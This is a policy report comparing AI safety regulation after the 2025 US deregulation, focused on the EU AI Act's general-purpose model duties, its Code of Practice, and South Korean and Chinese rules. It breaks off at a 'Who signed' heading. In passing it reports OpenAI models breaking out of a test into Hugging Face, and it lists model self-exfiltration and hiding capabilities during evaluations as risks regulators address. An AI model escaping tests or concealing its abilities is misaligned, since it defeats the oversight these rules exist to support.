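# Jurisdictions that kept or added binding AI safety rules after the United States turned to deregulation in 2025

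## What changed in the United States in 2025, and what counts as a binding safety rule

In January 2025 the United States federal government dropped the safety requirements it had placed on companies that develop the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Over the following months its leaders urged other governments to regulate AI lightly, but many did not take the advice. The European Union kept its AI Act, though it delayed and simplified parts of it. South Korea brought a general AI law into force, China added to its binding rules, and several smaller jurisdictions and US states passed laws too. Other governments loosened their rules or put off making any. This split matters to people who fund or carry out AI safety work because it helps show whether safety policy in one country can outlast a retreat in another.

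### The federal shift

The American requirements dated from 30 October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. An executive order instructs federal agencies and can bind private companies only through powers that a statute already gives the government. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to require reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to. The term meant a broadly capable model that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws for cyberattacks, and evading human control through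 deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards.

Companies had to describe their current and planned training and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how they guarded them. If they ran red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model, they had to share the results and say what they had done in response. Until NIST, the federal standards agency, wrote guidance for such tests, the reports had to include results on biological weapons, software exploits, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

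Section 4.2 required companies to tell the government what they were building and what they had found. It did not require them to run a particular test, fix a flaw or wait for permission before a release. The United States gave up a recent reporting regime in 2025, so the change was smaller than talk of abandoned AI regulation can suggest.

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The revocation is a single line, the 59th of 78 items in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Trump justified the list as a whole by citing diversity programmes, border policy, and the cost of climate policy and regulation, but gave no reason specific to AI.

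Trump gave those reasons three days later in Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He declared it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered that policy. If they couldn't do so immediately, they were to grant every exemption the law allowed in the meantime. Trump also asked for an action plan within 180 days, but he did not replace the reporting duties.

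Vice President JD Vance presented the new American position at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. According to the transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He suspected that large companies ask for safety regulation to protect their lead. He invited other countries to follow the American model "if it makes sense for your nations", but said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign rules that burden its technology companies. He complained by name about the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle content, and its data-protection law, the GDPR, but did not mention the AI Act. Towards the end he allowed that safety concerns do not all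 "go out the window, but focus matters".

Vance nominally left other governments free to regulate AI, provided they left American companies alone. But American companies build most of the most capable models, so any government that wanted to regulate those models had to regulate American companies, which he had warned against. The administration later put trade pressure on the European Union.

In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), delivered in July, Trump's advisers asked agencies to find and repeal rules that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment". They wanted the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, to review investigations it had opened under Biden in case these put too heavy a legal burden on AI. They also proposed steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws, an effort Trump took further in December 2025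 with the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But the plan also has sections on research into understanding and controlling AI models, methods for evaluating them, biosecurity, and government testing of frontier models for national security risks. Under the plan, the government would fund or perform this work itself while dropping obligations on developers.

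By December 2026 federal policy had moved part of the way back towards oversight, though only by voluntary means. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It lets developers give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, and it rules out any mandatory licence or preclearance. On 14 September Trump presented himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI (Associated Press, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026), but fifteen days later he and the leaders of several AI companies signed an accord that provides for internal and external reviews of the technology (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). In the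 November midterm elections Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 House seats (Mesa, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, 2026). This makes a federal AI statute easier to imagine from January 2027. But Trump has promised both to work with Democrats and to use his veto (Landers, *Midterm voters rebuke Trump, handing Democrats both chambers of Congress*, 2026), and an override would take about 67 senators and 290 representatives.

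### Binding rules, safety rules and compute

A binding rule here is a legal duty that an authority can enforce with orders, fines or exclusion from the market. A safety rule is a duty to assess, reduce or report serious harm from an AI model or system. Many AI laws impose binding duties unrelated to safety, and many safety policies are voluntary.

The EU AI Act has a binding safety rule that requires companies supplying the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission can fine companies that fail to do so. China's requirement to label AI-generated text, images and video is also binding, because regulators can punish services that ignore it. But this report does not count it as a safety rule, because labels do not limit what a malicious user can do with a model.

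The September 2026 accord in Washington is a voluntary safety commitment. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists its signatories as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. On 3 December they agreed with the president's AI task force on deadlines for four of its goals. They are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. The auditors may well find real problems, but Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, describes the accord as nonbinding, and a company that missed a deadline would not break any law.

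Voluntary promises can still have legal consequences. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making them, and to check that they match what the companies tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A company that misdescribes its safety practices might face an inquiry for doing so. That risk puts some pressure on companies, but it doesn't give any authority the power to order the safety work itself.

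Several other federal measures bind somebody and still fall outside the definition of a safety rule:

- In the June 2026 order Trump called for "Binding Operational Directives", but these tell federal agencies how to defend their own computers.
- He told the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computer systems. That applies existing criminal law to users and asks nothing of developers.
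- He had signed an order in July 2025 against federal use of AI models with ideological biases, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) counts among his achievements. It governs what the government buys, and its subject is political slant.

The administration at one point appeared to be moving toward stronger oversight. Before a draft of the June order circulated in May, some officials compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Both the draft and the final text forbid that approach.

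A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general AI models. To decide which models are capable enough to regulate, several lawmakers have used training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Biden set his reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. He also set a threshold for computing clusters, which counted if they could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or nearly twelve days, to train a model to the 10^26 threshold. Real training takes longer because no cluster sustains its theoretical maximum.

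Compute thresholds are convenient for lawmakers because a developer can estimate compute before training begins. But compute is only an indirect measure of danger, and a threshold misses any model that becomes dangerous with less. Trump's June 2026 order instead had the director of the National Security Agency decide which models qualify, based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Such tests measure one danger directly but not others, and outsiders cannot check the cutoff.

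### The claim under test

People who want AI safety work to last can support laws, public institutes and research groups in several countries, so that an election in one country does not end all of it. The claim under test is that this protects the work very little, because democracies loosen their rules together.

Correlation here means the degree to which other governments loosen AI safety rules when the United States does. A toy example with invented numbers shows how correlation raises the chance that every jurisdiction loosens its rules. Suppose the United States and three other jurisdictions each have an even chance of loosening over some period. If they act independently, the chance that all four loosen is 0.5^4, or about 6%. Now suppose that each of the other three loosens with probability q if the United States does and 1 − q if it does not. Each still has an even chance overall,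 but the chance that all four loosen becomes 0.5 × q^3. With q at 0.7, that is 17%. With q at 0.95, it is 43%, not much lower than the 50% risk of relying on the United States alone.

| Degree of correlation | How others respond when the United States loosens | What it predicts for 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tight | Most follow soon | Most governments with binding safety rules repeal, suspend or gut them, and most of those drafting new ones stop |
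| Loose | Some follow, or follow late | Some rules survive whole while others lose duties or acquire later start dates, and some drafts stall |
| Independence | The American change does not alter their odds | Governments tighten and loosen about as often as they would have anyway, for reasons of their own |

Delays are hard to score because a government that keeps its law but postpones the penalties has loosened its rules, though by much less than one that repeals the law. The period from January 2025 to December 2026 is also short for judging divergence, since legislatures are slow. A law that a parliament passed in 2024 may have survived 2025 only because nobody had yet tried to repeal it, and governments that follow the United States late will look independent until they act. New duties that a government adopted after January 2025, when it knew the American position, are better evidence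 of divergence than old duties it kept.

Governments can also loosen their rules at the same time without following one another, if the same companies lobby all of them or they all fear falling behind. The damage to someone who has spread safety work across countries is the same whatever the cause. The cause matters more for forecasting, because governments that loosened their rules to follow Washington might also follow it if it tightens its own.

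That possibility makes rule changes in late 2026 harder to interpret. A government that tightened its rules that autumn may have been departing from US policy or responding to the same advances in AI that the White House cited in June. The period from January 2025 to the June 2026 order is a better test because Washington's direction was clear then.

This report treats China separately throughout because the claim concerns democracies. China's rules are evidence that a major AI power can regulate while the United States does not, but not of whether democracies loosen their rules together. The European Union and South Korea are the most important cases for that question.

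## Four views of what the divergence shows

People who agree on what the EU, South Korea and China did disagree about what it shows. The independence view is that these governments chose their rules themselves, against American wishes. The delay view is that legislatures passed the laws before 2025 and they took effect on schedule, so the loosening is only delayed. Critics who hold the dilution view say that governments kept the texts but weakened the deadlines, penalties and staffing. The different-purpose view, which is mainly about China, is that its rules serve domestic control and therefore reveal little about safety policy in democracies.

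### Independence

Officials of the European Commission, the EU's executive, make the case for independence most openly. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, promised in autumn 2026 to keep enforcing the EU's rules and seeking an international agreement on AI security despite US resistance. She acknowledged that Washington opposes international regulation because it fears for innovation, but argued that well-made regulation builds the trust innovation depends on. In July, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, she had called the AI Act "the world's strongest framework" against the risks of advanced AI.

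Her colleagues put the argument in terms of self-government. Michael McGrath, the commissioner for democracy and justice, said in May 2026 that Europe's digital sovereignty "ultimately rests on our democratic sovereignty", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *‘When data moves, privacy rights travel with it’* (2026). Some of the boldest statements, though, are about subjects other than AI rules. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was describing the Union in general when she said that "Europe has chosen to forge its own path" (European Commission, *State of the Union 2026*, 2026). When Virkkunen wrote of "our sovereign legislations" in September 2025, she meant the EU's laws on online platforms and digital markets, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen defends application of European digital legislation*.

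The events of September 2026 support the independence view, because governments pursued AI regulation when they must have known Washington was against it. On 1 September Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, launched the Carolina Principles at a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina. The principles urge governments not to create new AI rules or regulators. *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026) reports that, on the same day, the Commission sent its first requests for information under the AI Act to more than 30 AI providers. Three weeks later, the leaders of 21 countries joined the Commission in calling for mandatory testing of frontier AI, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

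But Virkkunen herself plays down the divergence. At the G20 meeting she said that Americans often end up with similar protections through state laws and court cases, and that she did not see the contrast as "so like black and white", according to Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026). If she is right, Europe has defied the Trump administration without moving very far from the United States as a whole. The defiance may also be inconsistent. Nair reports in *G20 Endorses US Deregulatory AI Framework in Carolina Principles* that every G20 member endorsed the American text, which would include the EU and South Korea. The principles are nonbinding, so endorsing them commits a government to little, but a government that wanted to object could have refused.

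### Delay

On 4 July 2025, with businesses and a few member states asking for a pause in the AI Act, a Bloomberg reporter asked the European Commission when it would decide. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that there was "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause. He said the Commission could do very little about the deadlines because they were in a text that the EU's legislators had adopted and the Commission was obliged to enforce (European Commission, transcript of *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025*, 2025).

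Regnier meant this as reassurance that the law was firm, but a sceptic can draw a different conclusion. If the Commission kept to the timetable because it had no power to change it, the timetable reflects what legislators decided in 2024, not how Europe responded to Trump. Changing an EU law requires a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of the Parliament and the member states, so even a government that wanted to follow Washington at once would need a year or more. South Korea's parliament likewise passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026.

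On 11 February 2025, the day Vance spoke in Paris, the Commission said it would probably withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. Digital Watch's *EU denies US influence over AI regulation rollback* reports that Virkkunen attributed the decision to competitiveness and that the EU dismissed talk of American pressure. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says that US opposition may have played a part but that the proposal's prospects were already poor. Whatever the cause, the Commission moved to drop the draft within weeks of Trump's inauguration and left the adopted law in place, as someone who expects loosening to arrive late would predict.

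Later events offer evidence both for and against the delay view. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* that Virkkunen still opposed delaying the AI Act in September 2025. Within months, the Commission proposed a delay through the Digital Omnibus, which became law in 2026 and postponed and simplified parts of the Act. It moved one of the deadlines that Regnier had called fixed, the one for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of where people use them. That looks like the late loosening the delay view expects. But legislators could also have postponed the duties on general-purpose models while they were amending the Act, and they did not, so inertia alone no longer explains why those duties survived.

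The South Korean government decided to impose no fines for at least a year after its AI law took effect. Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, gives two reasons: businesses wanted more time, and even the EU, with a longer and phased timetable, was running late. Comparing South Korea only with the United States would miss the EU's influence. Governments that regulate also watch each other, and a delay by one gives others an excuse to delay.

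### Dilution

Critics of the Commission argue that the surviving laws hide a retreat. *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic* (2026), an essay on the website of the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Greens, treats the Digital Omnibus and Trump's order against state AI laws as parts of one movement. It notes that the Commission proposed the Omnibus in the same week that a draft of Trump's order leaked. More than 120 civil society groups called the Commission's package "the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history", and the Green MEP Alexandra Geese said it would dismantle Europeans' protection for the benefit of American technology companies. In *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026), Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, says that von der Leyen praises guardrails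 while the Commission works with the industry to deregulate.

Much of this criticism concerns rules other than the ones at issue here. The 120 groups objected to changes in data protection and weaker social and environmental rules, as well as to the treatment of AI. The National Law Review notes that the Omnibus kept the original timetable for the duties on general-purpose models, including the systemic-risk duties for the largest ones, and expanded the powers of the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces them. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the AI Act regulates too much, was disappointed for the opposite reason. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says Brussels only bought itself time.

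The complaint about enforcement is more relevant to frontier safety, and campaigners are not the only people making it. Axel Voss, a German lawmaker from von der Leyen's own party, said in autumn 2026 that enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving technology. Adam Satariano and Cecilia Kang of the New York Times reached a similar judgement in September after more than 20 interviews. Uuk summarises their article as saying that a law once hailed as a blueprint has become a cautionary tale, because fears about competitiveness slowed it, legislators postponed important parts, and shortages of staff and money hampered the rest. Satariano and Kang put the AI Office's safety unit at about 40 people. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, had counted 36 in July.

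Strictly, a rule has been diluted only if it used to be stronger. Some of the weaknesses critics name are original, so the evidence is more mixed than they suggest. Original weaknesses limit how much protection a law gives, but only later ones are evidence that governments loosen together. A staff of 40 is small for the job, but nobody in this debate shows that it used to be larger, and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission was hiring. Satariano and Kang note that when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the Hugging Face platform in July 2026, it was unclear whether the law covered the breach, because the Act generally exempts testing before release. That exemption was in the law from the start. South Korea's maximum fine of 30 million won, about $20,000, also predates Trump's return, but the decision not to impose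 it yet came afterwards.

### Different purpose

According to the different-purpose argument, China is weak evidence of divergence, even though it has added binding AI rules throughout this period and would be a leading case by a simple count. A one-party state has reason to control what chatbots tell its citizens and to trace who made a video. It would want such rules regardless of who governed in Washington or how dangerous AI turned out to be. Their survival is therefore not evidence about governments that face elections, lobbying by companies and pressure from an American ally. Many of the rules also concern labelling or censorship rather than safety.

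Chinese leaders do talk about AI safety. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) compares the two presidents' positions in November 2026. But a call for cooperation imposes no duty on Chinese developers, and it can serve diplomatic ends while the United States stands aside. Rules can also have mixed purposes. A government that, for political reasons, makes companies test and register their models gains inspectors and procedures that it could later use to check for dangerous capabilities.

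The same suspicion applies in milder form to democracies. At the Paris summit in February 2025, von der Leyen described the purpose of the AI Act as one set of safety rules for 450 million people in place of 27 national ones, according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. Her argument is at least as much about a single market as about danger. South Korean lawmakers boast that 80 to 90% of their law promotes the industry, Lee reports. But a second purpose can make a safety rule harder to repeal. Repealing the AI Act would encourage member states to write their own laws, which businesses would like even less, so some companies that dislike the Act have a reason to prefer amending it. A rule with several groups of supporters is therefore more useful than one that depends on fear of AI alone to someone who wants safety policy to outlast a change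 of mood in Washington.

### Which views can be true together

The delay and dilution views can both be true. A law can survive because repeal is slow and then lose force through small decisions that need no repeal. The different-purpose view is compatible with all the others, since someone who excludes China from the comparison still has to explain the rules in Europe and South Korea.

The independence and dilution views can both be true of the same law if they describe different parts of it. The EU, for example, kept its duties on the most capable models but postponed those on high-risk systems. Both views can also be true of the same decision. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, warned in a 2024 report that Europe was losing the innovation race to the United States and China, and the Commission based its simplification drive on that report. European leaders therefore had their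 own reason to loosen the rules before Trump took office, which counts against the idea that they copied him. But loosening the rules for European reasons still makes Europe a less reliable backstop.

The main conflict is between the independence and delay views. Both explain why a 2024 law was still in force in 2026, but they disagree about what its makers would do if they had to choose again. A strong form of the dilution view also conflicts with the independence view, because if the remaining rules are too weak to change how a frontier developer behaves, it matters little who chose them or why.

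### The questions that divide them

Four questions separate these views, and the answers need not be the same for every jurisdiction.

One question is whether the rules impose safety duties on frontier developers at all. Finding such duties in China would weaken the different-purpose view. Finding that the rules cover only labels, content or ordinary consumer protection would strengthen it, even outside China. The wording of a duty will not settle the matter alone. In an open letter of November 2026, The Future Society and other groups complain that Europe's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

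Another question is whether a government chose its rules again after January 2025. This best distinguishes the independence view from the delay view. Suppose, for illustration, that an adopted law has a 90% chance of surviving to the end of 2026 under the independence view and an 85% chance under the delay view. The law's survival would then barely favour independence, by 90 to 85. Now suppose the chance of a new safety duty in that period is 30% under independence and 5% under delay. A new duty would favour independence by six to one. If a government votes to reopen a law but leaves its safety duties unchanged, the strength of that evidence falls somewhere between the two.

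The Digital Omnibus was a vote of that middle kind. It also added two new binding prohibitions, on AI systems designed to make intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material, but these do not concern frontier risk. Von der Leyen's plans of September 2026 are weaker evidence than her language suggests. She spoke of the need to "pace the frontier", but the step she announced was to bring the leading laboratories together and discuss how Europe could support the industry's own efforts. Her new legislation was about children online. According to Satariano and Kang, she and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate further, partly because of what it might cost if other countries did not follow. Their hesitation is an example of correlation between governments' decisions. Virkkunen defended an old choice and declined to make a new one when she said on 9 October that the rules adopted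 two years earlier were adequate for rogue AI agents, as The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports.

Enforcement matters to every view except different purpose. Of the other three, only independence would predict that the Commission would order an American company to change or withdraw a model and hold to the order under threat of tariffs. The threats are real. Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price" after it announced a fine of €890 million on Google under its digital markets law, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Repeated requests for information that led to no further action despite evident breaches would favour dilution. Further postponements as each deadline approached would favour delay, and South Korea offers an early test because its fine-free period could end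 in January 2027. An absence of fines in Europe by December 2026 would prove little, because the AI Office has had its powers only since August and has no reason to fine companies that comply.

Studying only jurisdictions with binding rules cannot show whether the pattern holds more widely. The fair sample is every democracy that had such rules or was seriously drafting them in January 2025, including those that later dropped their drafts. If most of that group loosened their rules or stopped drafting, the EU and South Korea look like exceptions, and the dates on which they passed their laws would largely explain why. If about as many tightened as loosened, independence from US policy becomes the better explanation, even though Europe postponed some of its duties. A simple count would still mislead, because one large jurisdiction that keeps its rules may protect more people than several small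 ones. Frontier developers would find it hard to leave a market of 450 million people, but they could withdraw a model from a small country whose rules they disliked.

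## What the EU requires of general-purpose AI developers

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. Unlike Biden's reporting order, it requires developers of the most capable models to reduce the dangers their models pose as well as report them. The Act states these duties in a few short paragraphs, and the Code of Practice, a much longer voluntary document, describes one way to fulfil them.

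The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties a year later, on 2 August 2026. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) calls that year a grace period for companies to work with the AI Office on meeting the standards. A developer that ignored the duties during that year broke the law, but the Commission could not yet fine it. Companies have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply.

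### Duties for every general-purpose model

Article 53 applies to every "provider", roughly a company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the EU market. A provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and give this to the AI Office or national authorities on request. It must also give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand its abilities and limits. It needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect rights holders' opt-outs from data mining. It must also publish a summary of its training content, using a template from the AI Office. The European Commission's *Article 53* has the text as amended up to July 2026.

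These four requirements are binding, but they barely count as safety rules because a developer could meet them all and still release a dangerous model. Developers that publish a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence don't have to supply the two sets of documentation, though they still need the copyright policy and the training summary. This exception doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

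### The 10^25 threshold

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the model.

That definition is hard to apply before a model's testing is finished, so legislators added a presumption based on compute. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model that took more than 10^25 operations to train counts as having high-impact capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise. That threshold is a tenth of Biden's. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific advisory panel.

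A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (weight) for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters would then cross the threshold of 10^25 operations after about 24 trillion tokens. In December 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek described a model it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so by the same rule its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. Such a model would come under the safety duties only if the Commission designated it.

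A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will meet it, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The notice can therefore be due before training ends. With the notice, the provider may argue that its model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that this argument must be based on the model's capabilities. If the Commission finds the argument poorly supported, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. If the Commission itself designated the model, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months but must give new reasons.

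The Commission bases its enforcement on its guidelines for these requirements, but the guidelines are not law. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges.

The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter say they wrote it on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would carry the systemic-risk duties. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, add measures of capability or make the presumption quicker to contest. Article 51 lets the Commission change the number, but it was still 10^25 in the text of 27 July 2026.

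### Article 55

Four further duties apply to models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* gives them in full:

- evaluate the model by standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial (red-team) testing
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may come from the model's development, release or use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, with possible remedies
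- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

Article 55 is fully a safety rule because it requires developers to mitigate risks. But it does not specify how much risk is acceptable, how long a delay is "undue" or whether anyone outside the company must do the testing.

The Act's exemption for testing before release also left it unclear whether the Act covered OpenAI's July 2026 breach. The duty to mitigate covers risks from "the development" of a model, but the exemption is part of the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, so a company could argue that the Act does not cover an unreleased model at all.

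### The Code's safety chapter, step by step

The Code was meant to turn these general duties into procedures. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote three drafts, with comments from companies and civil society, and missed their original deadline of May 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties took effect. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, while the Safety and Security chapter applies only to those whose models carry systemic risk.

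A developer first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it will assess and limit systemic risk in all its models. For each main risk, it defines measurable capability tiers, including at least one its model has not reached, and describes the safeguards each tier would require. It also forecasts when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. The developer must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release, then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. So a developer that learns its next model will cross 10^25 operations has about seven weeks to submit its framework to the AI Office. Once the model is on the market, the developer must review the framework at least every twelve months.

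**Risk identification.** Every signatory has to examine four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, in areas such as critical infrastructure, public mental health and the concentration of power. For each risk, they write scenarios of how the harm might happen.

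In the analysis step, the developer then tests the model. Testers must draw out its abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and use methods that reduce the chance of the model hiding what it can do. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The developer also estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, though a verbal score such as "moderate" is enough.

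**Acceptance criteria.** A signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for tests that understate the model's abilities, for later improvements and for safeguards that fail. Suppose a company places a model in its serious cyber risk tier if the model can break into a well-defended network unaided. If a new model falls just short in testing, the margin might require the company to place it in that tier anyway. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again.

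This part of the chapter restrains developers the most, but it depends heavily on their own judgement because each company writes its own criteria. The Code sets no maximum probability of a catastrophe, so two developers could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models and both comply. Developers must justify their criteria to the AI Office, which may find their justification unconvincing.

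**Security.** The chapter requires companies to protect unreleased weights from theft by, at a minimum, a group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months, up to €1 million and existing attack infrastructure, but no prior access to the company. Companies must also guard against insiders, which the chapter defines to include AI models trying to copy themselves out. The chapter lets companies decide whether to plan for a hostile state, which could spend far more than €1 million. Models are exempt if they are less capable than one that anybody can already download.

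The developer gives the AI Office a model report by the day it releases the model. In the report, the developer explains why it considers the risks acceptable, what would overturn that conclusion and how it made the decision. It includes the evaluation results, along with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation so that officials can interpret the scores themselves. The developer also describes how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. Developers generally update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months.

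But the company does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model, and it does not have to wait for the Office to read the report. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version with its reasons for releasing the model.

**External evaluation.** Qualified evaluators with no financial or managerial ties to the developer must also test the model. A company is exempt if it looked for evaluators early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. It is also exempt if the model is no more capable or risky than one already accepted as safe. A model released before the Code's publication can serve as that comparison unless there is reason to think its risks are unacceptable. This second exemption mainly helps companies releasing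 smaller versions of old models rather than new frontier models.

After releasing a model, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

**Serious incidents.** The chapter replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines, which run from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement:

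| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-copying of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company must report an incident once it reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The chapter also directs companies to search media and police reports, research papers and incident databases, because a company that monitors its models poorly will learn of incidents late and report them late.

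The chapter also has rules on management. For example, a senior executive who does not also run research or products should monitor the risks, and a board committee or similar body should oversee the process. These rules were unclear, so in October 2026 the European Commission published a study of how to read them, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, with a checklist for companies.

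### How a voluntary code supports a binding duty

Signing the Code is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. The Code has legal weight because Article 55(2) lets providers rely on an approved code to show that they meet the four duties, and Article 53 has a matching provision. The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they showed compliance another way.

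The Commission could not fine a signatory for stopping external evaluations, because the promise to do them was voluntary. But the company would lose its standard proof that it met Article 55, and the Commission could demand other proof and fine the company if it had none.

The Code is a recognised way for providers to demonstrate compliance until European standards bodies publish a harmonised standard for these duties. Providers that follow the standard will be legally presumed to comply, to the extent that it covers the duties. This presumption is stronger than the recognition the Code offers.

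A developer that neither adheres to the Code nor follows such a standard has the same duties under the Act, but must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The Act does not list what would be adequate. The developer would presumably have to describe its own methods of evaluation, mitigation, incident reporting and security, and persuade officials that they achieve as much as the Code's. ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* notes that companies outside the Code might also face more scrutiny.

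### Who signed

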